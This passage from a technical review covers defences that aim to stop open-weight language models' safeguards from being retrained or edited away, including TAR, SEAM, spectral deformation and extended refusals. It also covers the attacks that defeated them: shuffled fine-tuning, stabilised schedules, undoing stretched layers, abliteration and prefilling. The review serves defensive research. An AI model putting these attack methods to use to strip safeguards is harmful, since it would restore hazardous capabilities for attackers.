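Here $x$ is harmless text and $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The other part is a penalty that grows as the residual stream $h_\theta$ moves away from $h_{\theta_0}$, its value after step 1.

In principle, step 4 requires the developer to work out how each original weight affects the outcome of all 64 attack steps, which takes far too much computation with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, $A(\theta) = \theta + \delta$, and so applies the gradient computed at the attacked copy directly to the original. This is an approximation, because $\delta$ would change if the attack started from different weights.

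For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with a tamper-resistance loss that maximises the entropy of the model's predictions than with one that maximises the attacker's own loss. When they maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it spike in the first few steps and stay low afterwards, so an attacker only had to keep training. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, which means it is guessing. By the end of training with the entropy loss, the attacked copy was guessing on hazardous text throughout the simulated attack.

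For refusals they used the loss from direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model to prefer one answer over another:

$$L_{\mathrm{TR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{A(\theta)}(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_{A(\theta)}(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is a refusal, $y^-$ is a harmful answer to the same request, $\pi_{A(\theta)}$ gives their probabilities in the attacked copy, $\pi_0$ gives them in the base model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer rises in the attacked copy compared with the base model.

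The simulated attackers matter just as much, because the defence works best against attacks like those in its training. Early versions of TAR failed against attackers who trained the model on harmless and hazardous data in sequence. After Tamirisa and colleagues added such an attacker to the simulation, the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions after this type of attack dropped from 58.7% to 29.7%. Lengthening the simulated attacks in the inner loop from 8 steps to 64 also kept the real attacker's loss high for longer.

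### What TAR achieved

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and covered three domains of dangerous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the model on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is close to the hazardous material but does not include it. Guessing gives a score of 25%. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other two domains. RMU in the table is an earlier unlearning method.

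| Domain | Model | Hazardous questions, before attack | Hazardous questions, after attack (average) | Ordinary questions, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| | RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| | TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | Undefended | 47.8% | 47.8% | 68.2% |
| | RMU | 27.5% | 46.0% | 67.6% |
| | TAR | 28.4% | 27.1% | 56.5% |
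| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 46.4% | 46.4% | 68.2% |
| | RMU | 29.5% | 42.2% | 66.8% |
| | TAR | 23.6% | 28.6% | 60.7% |

TAR resisted these attacks better than RMU, but its biosecurity accuracy varied widely around the average, which matters because an attacker needs only one method that works. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or below, while six raised it above 50%. The two most effective attacks used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a widely used method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They raised accuracy to 62% and 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%.

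The defence also reduces ordinary ability by 10.6 percentage points on average. Developers can recover some of that ability by lowering $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$, but this makes the model less resistant to attack. In biosecurity, a model trained with a quarter of the usual value scored 62.5% on ordinary questions and 39.9% on hazardous ones after attack.

Removing one stage of the method at a time shows what each contributes. Without the simulated attacks, accuracy on hazardous biology questions after attack went back up to 61.6%. Without the initial safeguard, it stayed at 35.5%, but the model answered 47.3% of those questions correctly *before* any attack. The outer loop scores only attacked copies, so the method relies on the initial safeguard to make the released model safe.

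Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR on eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They ran 750 outer steps with 64 inner steps each, or about 48,000 steps of simulated attack, to make the model resist attacks of 500 steps. They list the compute needed to scale to larger models as a limitation.

Honest users can still adapt a TAR model to some extent. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions by about 5 points, while its accuracy on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, when TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model also loses much of its ordinary ability. This suits the defender when the user is hostile, but a biology company whose training data happen to include some of the restricted material could ruin its model in the same way.

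The refusal version did much worse. After five fine-tuning attacks on examples of harmful compliance, the TAR model's attack success rate on HarmBench jailbreak prompts averaged 63.9%, less than nine points below the undefended model's 72.5%. Before any attack, the TAR model's rate was 31.4%, about twice the undefended model's 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 8.1 to 6.3. Yet by the end of training, the simulated attacks had almost stopped shifting the model's preference for refusals. The real attacks used different data and ran for longer, which probably explains much of the difference between the simulated and real results.

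### Representation Noising, Vaccine and Booster

Other defences against harmful fine-tuning avoid simulating a long attack. Representation Noising, or RepNoise, tries to destroy the information that an attacker would build on. It trains the model to minimise

$$L_{\text{harmless}} - \alpha\, L_{\text{harmful}} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first two terms keep the model good at harmless text and make it bad at predicting harmful answers. In the last term, $z$ stands for the model's internal representations of a harmful text $x$, and the KL divergence measures how far their distribution is from random noise. The method pushes these representations towards noise at every layer.

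Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training and teaches the model to give safe answers anyway, so that the shifts caused by later fine-tuning should do less damage. Booster simulates a single step of harmful training and penalises the model according to how much that step would lower the loss on harmful data. It therefore aims to slow the attacker's progress per step, while TAR's training objective measures the model's state along a longer attack.

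RepNoise did poorly in Tamirisa and colleagues' refusal test, with an attack success rate of 74.5% after fine-tuning. However, the RepNoise model was based on Llama-2-7B, so the figure isn't directly comparable with TAR's.

### What happened when other researchers repeated the tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked the published TAR and RepNoise models again. They used only fine-tuning, the kind of attack that both defences were claimed to resist. For TAR, they tested only the biosecurity version because the refusal version's reported benefit was marginal.

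Qi and colleagues often needed only to repeat the original attack to defeat these defences. The original tests had presented the attacker's training examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that had failed or only partly succeeded in the original tests. The most successful run of each attack raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions above 60%, close to the undefended model's. For RepNoise, the most harmful runs in two of the three settings produced models about as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack. Someone attacking a model on their own computer can try repeatedly, so the worst of several runs matters more than the average.

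The attacks worked more reliably with widely used training software than with the defenders' own code, and a small change to the training schedule also helped. This is because the attacker's first few steps against TAR had enormous gradients, which probably pushed the weights off course and ruined the model. Routine techniques for keeping training stable prevented this, and the attacker's loss then fell smoothly. Qi and colleagues suspect that much of TAR's resistance came from this early instability, in which case TAR protects mainly against careless attackers.

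They also doubted that either defence had removed what it was meant to. An early TAR model scored near 25% on the hazardous questions in the standard format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Fine-tuning RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning TAR on text it was meant to retain brought back much of the hazardous knowledge. Since that text didn't contain the hazardous facts, the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

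Some problems were in the evaluations. About three quarters of RepNoise's test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack it. TAR's headline result was an average over 28 attacks at the time. Twenty of these were variations on one dataset, and only two were the parameter-efficient attacks that beat it. A later TAR model was no longer identifiable in chat format, but it became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

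### The reply, and what remains of the claims

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of these findings and traced them to two errors. First, training data meant to be harmless contained hazardous material, which caused the weakness in chat format. The weakness disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained. Second, their software had overridden the random settings, so test attacks presented examples in orders already used to train the defence. After they fixed this, results at 1,000 steps varied from run to run, but they still found that the defence consistently resisted most attacks for 500 steps.

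The first version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) claimed resistance to "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, with attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The final version claims resistance to only hundreds of steps.

One disagreement remains over attacks that use retained text. In the final version, two such 500-step attacks left accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge at 24%, whereas Qi and colleagues largely restored the knowledge. Their attack ran for 1,000 steps with a steadier schedule, and either difference could explain the different results.

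The number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands is an unreliable measure of tamper resistance on its own, because the same attack with the same number of steps could fail on one run and succeed on the next. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the usual measure and credits TAR with resisting hundreds of steps.

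Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which changes a defence resists, just as a TL-15 rating states that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Within the stated limits, evaluators should design attacks around the particular defence, use well-tested software, repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst outcome. They should also check for damage to the model's other abilities and safeguards. Anyone claiming that a model has unlearned something should first test it with other question formats and after fine-tuning it on unrelated data.

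A defence that an expert could break would not meet these strict requirements, but it would still be useful if it stopped honest customers from accidentally training away a model's refusals.

### Blocking the attacker's gradient

Li and colleagues' 2026 method, Gradient-Sealed Unlearning, tries to weaken the training signal itself. Many units inside a model's MLP layers pass their input through a function similar to

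$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

This function is flat for negative $z$, so no gradient flows back through the unit. The functions in current models behave similarly when $z$ is far enough below zero. If forbidden text pushes the right units into that flat region, less gradient is available for fine-tuning on that text.

To find those units, the developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on examples from the forbidden domain and notes which units' inputs rise. The developer then trains the original model to push those inputs well below zero on forbidden text, suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ability. Unlike TAR, this method doesn't simulate an attack at every update.

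In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues completely blocked the training signal through the 10% of units in each layer that they expected to matter most. This reduced the attacker's gain by 24.35%, more than blocking the same number of random units did. So the chosen units do help the model acquire the forbidden ability, but about three quarters of the gain remained. Li and colleagues report that the full method was more resistant than ordinary unlearning methods in several model families, on WMDP and on the test with facts about authors.

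Their definition of a successful attack is also more careful than a step count. The attack must raise the forbidden ability above one threshold while keeping ordinary ability above another. A defence would therefore pass if every attack in the stated class that restored the forbidden ability also pushed ordinary ability below its threshold.

That proviso is hard to meet. Qi and colleagues recall that slightly adapted attacks later broke many published defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier). A flat region in an activation function is an obvious target, since an attacker with the weights can look for ways to move the units out of it. Gradient sealing needs independent testing of the kind TAR received.

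All of these methods are also designed for attackers who fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls this an incomplete notion of tamper resistance. Kuo and colleagues found that abliteration alone raised the attack success rate against a TAR-trained Llama 3.1 8B from 5% to 26% on one set of harmful requests.

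## Making harmful retraining backfire or stall

TAR tries to keep a model safe after an attacker has retrained it. Other defences aim to make the retrained model useless, or to make harmful training so unstable or weak that it fails. Some work well against an attacker who retrains the model in the expected way, but they have done much worse where researchers have tested them against abliteration, which needs no training.

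### A model that destroys itself

Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" in 2023. Wang, Zhu and Wang developed the idea for language models in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025), with a method called SEAM. SEAM makes training on harmful examples also damage the model's general ability, so that the model can barely answer anything afterwards.

Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. SEAM's self-destructive loss is the similarity between them:

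$$L_{\mathrm{sd}}(\theta) = \cos(g_a, g_b) = \frac{\langle g_a, g_b\rangle}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity equals 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The developer trains the model to make it as low as possible.

A model with only two weights shows why this helps. Suppose the harmful gradient is $g_a = (1, 0)$. Training moves against the gradient, so a step of size 0.1 changes the weights by $(-0.1, 0)$ and lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1. The same step changes the harmless loss by about $-0.1\,\langle g_b, g_a\rangle$:

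- In an ordinary model with $g_b = (0.6, 0.8)$, the harmless loss falls by 0.06. Harmful training makes the model slightly better at everything else.
- In a SEAM model with $g_b = (-0.8, 0.6)$, the harmless loss rises by 0.08. Each step towards harmful answers costs some general ability.

This arithmetic holds only for small steps, since both gradients change with the weights. The cosine also does not measure the gradients' lengths. A model that already does well on harmless text has a short $g_b$, so the first few steps may do little damage.

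The attacker can also train on harmless examples at the same time. In the SEAM model above, the two gradients add up to $(0.2, 0.6)$, and a step against that sum lowers *both* losses by 0.02. The harmful loss falls only a fifth as fast as it would with harmful examples alone, but it falls without damaging the model. SEAM can fully block this attack only if the two gradients are exactly opposed, and real gradients with billions of components won't be.

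SEAM has two other terms:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{ul}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{up}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{sd}}.$$

The unlearning term $L_{\mathrm{ul}}$ makes harmful answers less likely, so the attacker has to train for longer and does more damage to the model. The term $L_{\mathrm{up}}$ trains the model to answer harmful prompts with refusals that Wang and colleagues collected from GPT-4o. When they left out $L_{\mathrm{up}}$, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of random guessing. When they left out $L_{\mathrm{sd}}$, attacked models kept their general ability, so this term causes the self-destruction.

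Minimising the cosine requires the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is far too large to compute for a language model. Wang and colleagues needed only its product with certain vectors $v$, which they estimated from two gradients at slightly different weights:

$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Even with this shortcut, the self-destructive term roughly tripled the training time.

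### How well SEAM resists fine-tuning

Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2 7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the original. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The model mostly stayed harmless at low rates, but at the highest rate its general score fell below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests.

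They also mixed harmful examples into harmless data. When 20% of the data were harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score, an average rating from a classifier, reached 76.6%. The SEAM model's score reached 9.5%, and its general ability stayed intact. Mixed training in the two-weight example also left the model working but slowed harmful learning.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if harmfulness exceeds 10% *and* the general score exceeds 30%. Some limit like the second is needed because a model can look very harmful when judged by its willingness to comply, yet be too damaged to help anyone much. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for tampering, also limits how much ability an attack may destroy for this reason. When Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the others, one attack, the weakest, succeeded by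 their rule, with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%.

SEAM did much worse in a later test. Kuo and colleagues trained it into Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The attack success rate was 73.4%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model and 50.4% for TAR. They used a different base model and different defence data from the earlier test, and their attack made 20 passes over its examples. Any of these could explain the worse result. Still, a developer can't assume SEAM will work on a new model without testing it.

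### Making training unstable

An attacker has to take small training steps wherever the loss curves sharply. If the loss along one weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}L\theta^2$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta L$, so training diverges once $\eta$ exceeds $2/L$. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this limit to "lock" open models. The method raises the curvature so far that training on any task becomes too slow and unstable to succeed.

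*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called SpecDef and proves that an attacker can defeat it. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a large number $\alpha$. After each of these matrices, it inserts a new layer that shrinks the result by the same factor. The model's answers stay the same, apart from rounding.

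If a model multiplies its input by a single weight, 2, we can rewrite that weight as $a \times b$, with $a = 0.001$ and $b = 2000$, without changing the output. But increasing $a$ by 0.001 now doubles the output. With squared error as the loss and an input of 1, the curvature along $a$ is $b^2$, or 4 million, so any step size above 0.0000005 makes training diverge. In a larger model, steps small enough for $a$ are far too small for the other weights, and at some point updates become too small to have any effect.

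Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a Llama 3.1 8B model that had unlearned hazardous biology. They counted an attack as successful if it raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions above 60%. With $\alpha$ = 10,000, every attack diverged at all five learning rates they tried. They also tested ten earlier defences, including TAR and RepNoise, and each failed at one or more of these rates. Editing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model with SpecDef took under 15 seconds, and scores on general tests changed by no more than about a point.

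A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. In a harmful fine-tuning test at the lowest learning rate, training the unmodified model to its target took about 293 steps. With $\alpha$ = 1,000, the three runs ended after about 33 steps on average. At least one diverged, but average final harmfulness was 67%. Larger weights produce larger gradients, which speed up training as long as it stays stable. Developers using SpecDef therefore have to check the multiplier at many learning rates before release.

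SpecDef stops harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful, so a hospital couldn't adapt the model to its own records. SEAM and TAR leave some room for harmless fine-tuning. SpecDef would suit a developer who wants people to run a model but never adapt it.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest curvature. The Hessian consists of blocks, and they consider a block that is a product of three matrices, $A$, $B$ and $C$, where $B$ is one of the model's weight matrices. Then

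$$\sigma_{\max}(H) \;\ge\; c_1 c_2\,\sigma_{\max}(B)\,\sigma_i(A)\,\sigma_j(C),$$

for any choice of $i$ and $j$. Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is a matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma_i$ is its $i$-th largest, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the cosines of two angles, which measure how well the important directions of neighbouring matrices line up. Raising $\sigma_{\max}(B)$ raises the bound in proportion. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, a cosine is close to zero and the bound guarantees very little, so the developer may have to stretch more layers or more singular values.

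Standard results then link curvature to training time. For Nesterov's method, the fastest that uses only gradients on smooth, bowl-shaped losses, the number of steps that guarantees a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum is

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta_*$ the minimum and $L$ at least as large as the top curvature. Formulas like this describe the worst case in a whole class of problems. They don't prove that every attack on a particular model will be slow, and the faster training at $\alpha$ = 1,000 shows that the difference matters. Rosati and colleagues also tried three optimisers that adapt to curvature or to the shape of the weight matrices, and none got past SpecDef at high enough multipliers.

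The defence's assumption most likely to fail is that the attacker won't change the network's structure. Rosati and colleagues concede that an attacker could undo the stretching by combining each stretched matrix with the layer that compensates for it, just as $0.001 \times 2000$ gives 2 again. They didn't try to disguise the added layers, because they had found a more general attack that would work anyway. If the largest singular value in $n$ layers is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers, each of which does part of the stretching. With $k = 3$, a largest singular value of 1,000,000 becomes 100.

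This is a bad trade for the defender, because the computing resources an attacker needs grow only with the logarithm of $\alpha$. On a protected model that started with 360 million parameters, undoing the lock required a network about 4 times as large for $\alpha$ = 100,000 and about 10 times as large for $\alpha$ = 10 million. At the higher value, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A well-equipped home computer could handle that, but the same proportional increases on a large model would require far more computing resources.

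Rosati and colleagues show that, if inputs are bounded and the network's other components don't amplify signals or their derivatives much, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. Any defence that relies on unlimited curvature is therefore open to the same attack as SpecDef. The researchers recommend such methods for what they call the safety regime, where there is no attacker and the aim is to stop customers from accidentally training safeguards away, but say the methods can't guarantee protection in the security regime, where there is a motivated attacker.

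Apple's *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* rebuilds parts of the model so that training takes more memory. The changes also slow the backward pass, which computes gradients, more than they slow ordinary use. The researchers report that the lock withstood attackers who knew exactly how it worked. Given TAR's history, there is good reason to wait for other people to attack the lock before relying on that result.

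### Making the training signal weaker

Spectral deformation makes the attacker's steps too violent, while gradient sealing tries to make them too feeble. Li and colleagues do this by training the original model with a penalty on the units they picked out using a disposable copy,

$$L_{\mathrm{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(u - \tau)^2\big],$$

where $u$ is a unit's input on forbidden text and $\tau$ is a negative threshold. The penalty disappears once $u$ is below $\tau$, where the unit passes back almost no gradient.

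Their theorem limits how much of the forbidden ability $S$ the attacker can gain in a single small step:

$$\Delta S \;\le\; \eta\, K\, \lVert \Pi g\rVert + O(\eta^2).$$

Here $\Pi g$ is the part of the attacker's gradient $g$ that lies along weight directions affecting the forbidden ability, and $K$ limits how fast that ability can change. The theorem assumes that $S$ is smooth and that all other directions have no immediate effect on it. It bounds only one step of plain gradient descent, not a whole attack, and it does not guarantee that sealing makes $\Pi g$ small. In their experiments on language models, Li and colleagues measured the slopes of the selected units, which are only one factor in the gradient.

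A tiny network illustrates the idea. Its output on a forbidden input is $w \times u$, where $w$ is a weight and $u$ an internal activation. If $w = 0$, the output is zero whatever $u$ is. An attacker who wants an output of 1 takes one training step with learning rate $\eta$, which changes $w$ to $\eta u$ and the output to $\eta u^2$. If $u = 1$, the output rises by $\eta$. If the defence has reduced $u$ to 0.1, it rises by only $0.01\,\eta$, even though the two models gave identical answers at release.

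However, in this example the attacker can make up the whole difference by taking steps 100 times as large. In a real model, such large steps might wreck other abilities, and gradient sealing may depend on that damage to deter attackers. Only attacks at many learning rates could settle whether it does. In their tests with facts about fictional authors, Li and colleagues chose one learning rate for each model using the undefended version, then used the same rate against every defence. Given how the earlier defences fared when Rosati and colleagues varied the rate, this leaves a large gap in the evidence.

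The results are also uneven. For the author facts, Li and colleagues recorded the highest forbidden score an attack reached while keeping at least 90% of the model's normal performance. When the attacker's facts differed from the defender's, sealing lowered this score from 50.1% to 27.9% in Llama 3.2 1B, but only from 98.5% to 98.4% in Qwen3.5-9B.

On WMDP biology questions, the sealed model scored 34.1% after a 125-step attack, while the undefended model scored 65.4%. But a model treated with RMU, the older unlearning method, scored 34.8% in the same test. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that RMU models' scores rose back to 64.9% on average, using a different base model and 500-step attacks, so Li and colleagues' attack was probably mild.

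In Qwen3.5-2B, sealing reduced the average slope of the selected units by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on ordinary text, so most of the training signal could still pass through them. Li and colleagues say their comparison doesn't establish that the sealed model learned uniformly more slowly, because it started with a lower forbidden score and its lead narrowed during the attack.

### Abliterating the protected models

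Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM and TAR against abliteration, which neither was built to resist. They trained each defence into Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated the resulting models and sent them harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public dataset. They also measured the models' general knowledge with MMLU.

| Model | Attack success before abliteration | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
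| Undefended | 13% | 85% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% | 48.4% |

Abliteration did not trigger SEAM's trap. The model's MMLU score fell by 1.5 points, and it then answered most harmful requests. On two other sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, the attack succeeded 96% and 93% of the time.

TAR resisted abliteration better, but the defended model scored more than 20 points lower on MMLU than the undefended one. Some of the apparent resistance may be lost ability, since a weaker model gives fewer answers that a judge would rate as harmful. Kuo and colleagues suggest another explanation, that TAR keeps harmful and harmless requests further apart in the model's activations. The benefit also depends on the model. On Gemma 3 1B, abliteration succeeded 76% of the time against TAR, compared with 93% for the undefended version.

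The rates after abliteration favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. When they picked a single variant in advance, using separate prompts, the rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. With ten variants, the rates were 70% and 15%. An attacker can realistically try ten variants, so SEAM fails even without an exhaustive search. TAR's result depends more on how many variants the attacker tries.

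In another table in the same paper, TAR scores 83% after abliteration. According to the appendix, that experiment used a different automatic judge, BeaverDam-7B, and took its requests from a held-out part of BeaverTails. Kuo and colleagues don't comment on the gap. The undefended model and SEAM also scored higher in that table, at 99% and 98%, which would fit a stricter judge. But TAR rose by 57 points and the others by only 14 and 25, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of the judge from that of the requests.

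The appendix also doesn't explain why TAR's rate on HarmBench is 33% in one table and 77% in another. TAR seems to weaken abliteration somewhat on this model, but the reduction was 59 points under one set of conditions and 16 under the other, so a developer shouldn't rely on the 26% figure.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, covers a wider range of safeguards. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct (whose developers built safety into its original training) and a Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard. One kind of attack combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other removed the refusal signal from the model's internal representations. The attacks substantially raised the rate of harmful answers without any training.

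Kuo and colleagues found that, on Llama 3.2 1B with SEAM, attack success on BeaverTails rose from 5% to 14% with prefilling, 38% with abliteration and 61% with both. A developer who tests each attack only on its own could miss much of the risk.

### Why resistance to retraining doesn't carry over

The defences in this section interfere with the gradient steps of fine-tuning: SEAM makes them damage the model's general ability, spectral deformation makes them diverge, and gradient sealing weakens them. Abliteration edits the refusal direction out of the weights directly, without gradient steps, so these defences do not obstruct it.

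SEAM trains the model to refuse, so it leaves a refusal signal that abliteration can target. Spectral deformation should be even more vulnerable, because each added layer restores the original signal before passing it on, which should leave the refusal direction exactly where it was in the unprotected model. Rosati and colleagues tested only retraining attacks and acknowledge that their work doesn't address attacks on a model in use.

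Gradient sealing instead aims to stop a model from acquiring or regaining a particular ability. Abliteration requires no learning, so it can still expose knowledge that the model has but refuses to share, though it gives an attacker nothing if the model lacks that knowledge. Kuo and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that defences will remain open to simple attacks if they only suppress harmful answers and leave the knowledge in place.

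Resistance to abliteration doesn't protect a model against harmful retraining either. When Kuo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to withstand simulated abliteration, harmful fine-tuning still succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

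## Training refusals to survive abliteration

Abliteration succeeds because a model's refusals depend on a signal in its activations, called the refusal direction, that an attacker can find and delete. Developers can prepare by training the model to refuse without it. At least four methods attempt this, and they differ in how closely the training resembles the attack. Extended refusals change only the wording of the answers the model trains on. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) and DeepRefusal suppress the refusal direction during training. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) edits the weights of a temporary copy, as an attacker would, and uses the result to train the model.

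### Extended refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words, whatever the request. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suggest that this uniformity makes abliteration easy. For this defence, the group, which also worked on restoring refusals to the Dolphin models, taught models to explain each refusal at length, without including the attack in the training.

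They collected 4,289 harmful prompts from four public datasets and had GPT-4o write the answers. Each answer gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then offers a short ethical reason. A request for ways to fake an email address, for example, gets a general description of email spoofing before the refusal. To keep the models useful, the researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned on all 10,000 examples, for which the usual loss is

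$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the desired answer and $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities. Since there is no simulated attack, the method costs no more than any other fine-tuning run on 10,000 fairly long answers.

Abu Shairah and colleagues abliterated an ordinary and a retrained version of each of three models and asked each version 550 harmful questions. They tried directions from every layer and from several positions in the prompt. For each model, they kept the direction that removed the most refusals while leaving more than 70% of answers coherent.

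| Model | Refusals before abliteration | Refusals after | Coherent answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, ordinary | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-2 7B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
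| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ordinary | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

Abliteration lowered refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points in the ordinary models and by at most 9.1 points in the retrained ones. It also did more damage to the retrained models. In the retrained Qwen2.5 1.5B, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 26.7 to 49.5, compared with a rise from 24.1 to 24.7 in the ordinary version. When removing a direction eliminated more refusals, it also tended to reduce general ability more.

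### Why longer refusals might help

Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that a short stock apology leaves a concentrated pattern in the activations, which a single direction can capture. In their view, a refusal that describes the topic, declines and explains why draws on more of the model, so the refusal signal should spread over many dimensions. Deleting one dimension would then leave most of the signal in place.

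The evidence for this account is the distance between the model's average activation on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, abliteration shrank this distance by 37.8% in the ordinary model and by 13.4% in the retrained one. The other two models show the same pattern. The distances that remain after abliteration fit the account less well. In Llama-2, the distance was 83.3 in the ordinary model and 61.0 in the retrained one, yet the ordinary model refused 20.7% of the questions and the retrained one 92.7%. Distances in two different models aren't strictly comparable, but distance can't fully explain the difference in refusals, and it doesn't show how many dimensions the signal occupies.

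Brugere and colleagues describe the method a little differently, as spreading refusal across token positions. A retrained model writes an overview first and refuses some sentences later, when it can react to its own text as well as the prompt. A direction that an attacker estimates from activations at the end of the prompt may capture little of that later decision. If this is why the defence works, an attacker might do better by measuring activations at other positions, which Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't test.

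The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure, because a language model labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and such a judge can count a garbled answer as safe. In the abliterated Llama-2, 10.9% of the answers were incoherent. If the judge counted all of them as refusals, the model properly refused about 82% of the questions, which is still four times the ordinary model's rate. With a second judge, Llama Guard, the refusal rate for Qwen2.5 1.5B was 89.3% instead of 96.7%. This difference of 7.4 points is larger than the maximum of 4 reported in the paper's appendix.

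Abu Shairah and colleagues also did not measure how much useful detail the overview gives about the subject of a harmful request before the model refuses. They did not test harmless questions that sound dangerous, either. A model that now refuses 100% of harmful prompts may well refuse more of those too, and neither MMLU nor perplexity would measure this. The researchers acknowledge that long explanations could annoy users and that cleverly worded prompts might still work.

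### ReFAT: refusing without the signal

Suppressing the refusal direction during training is a more direct defence. In an invented example, a model refuses when two internal signals add up to more than 2. On a harmful request, the main signal is 3 and a weaker one is 0.5, so the model refuses. Abliteration removes the main signal, which leaves only 0.5, and the model answers. If the developer removes the main signal during training and still trains the model to refuse, the loss falls only if the weaker signal grows. Once that signal reaches 2.5, the model refuses with or without the main one.

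The weaker signal may also grow on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which causes over-refusal. If the signal becomes strong enough to produce refusals by itself, it may also be strong enough for an attacker to find.

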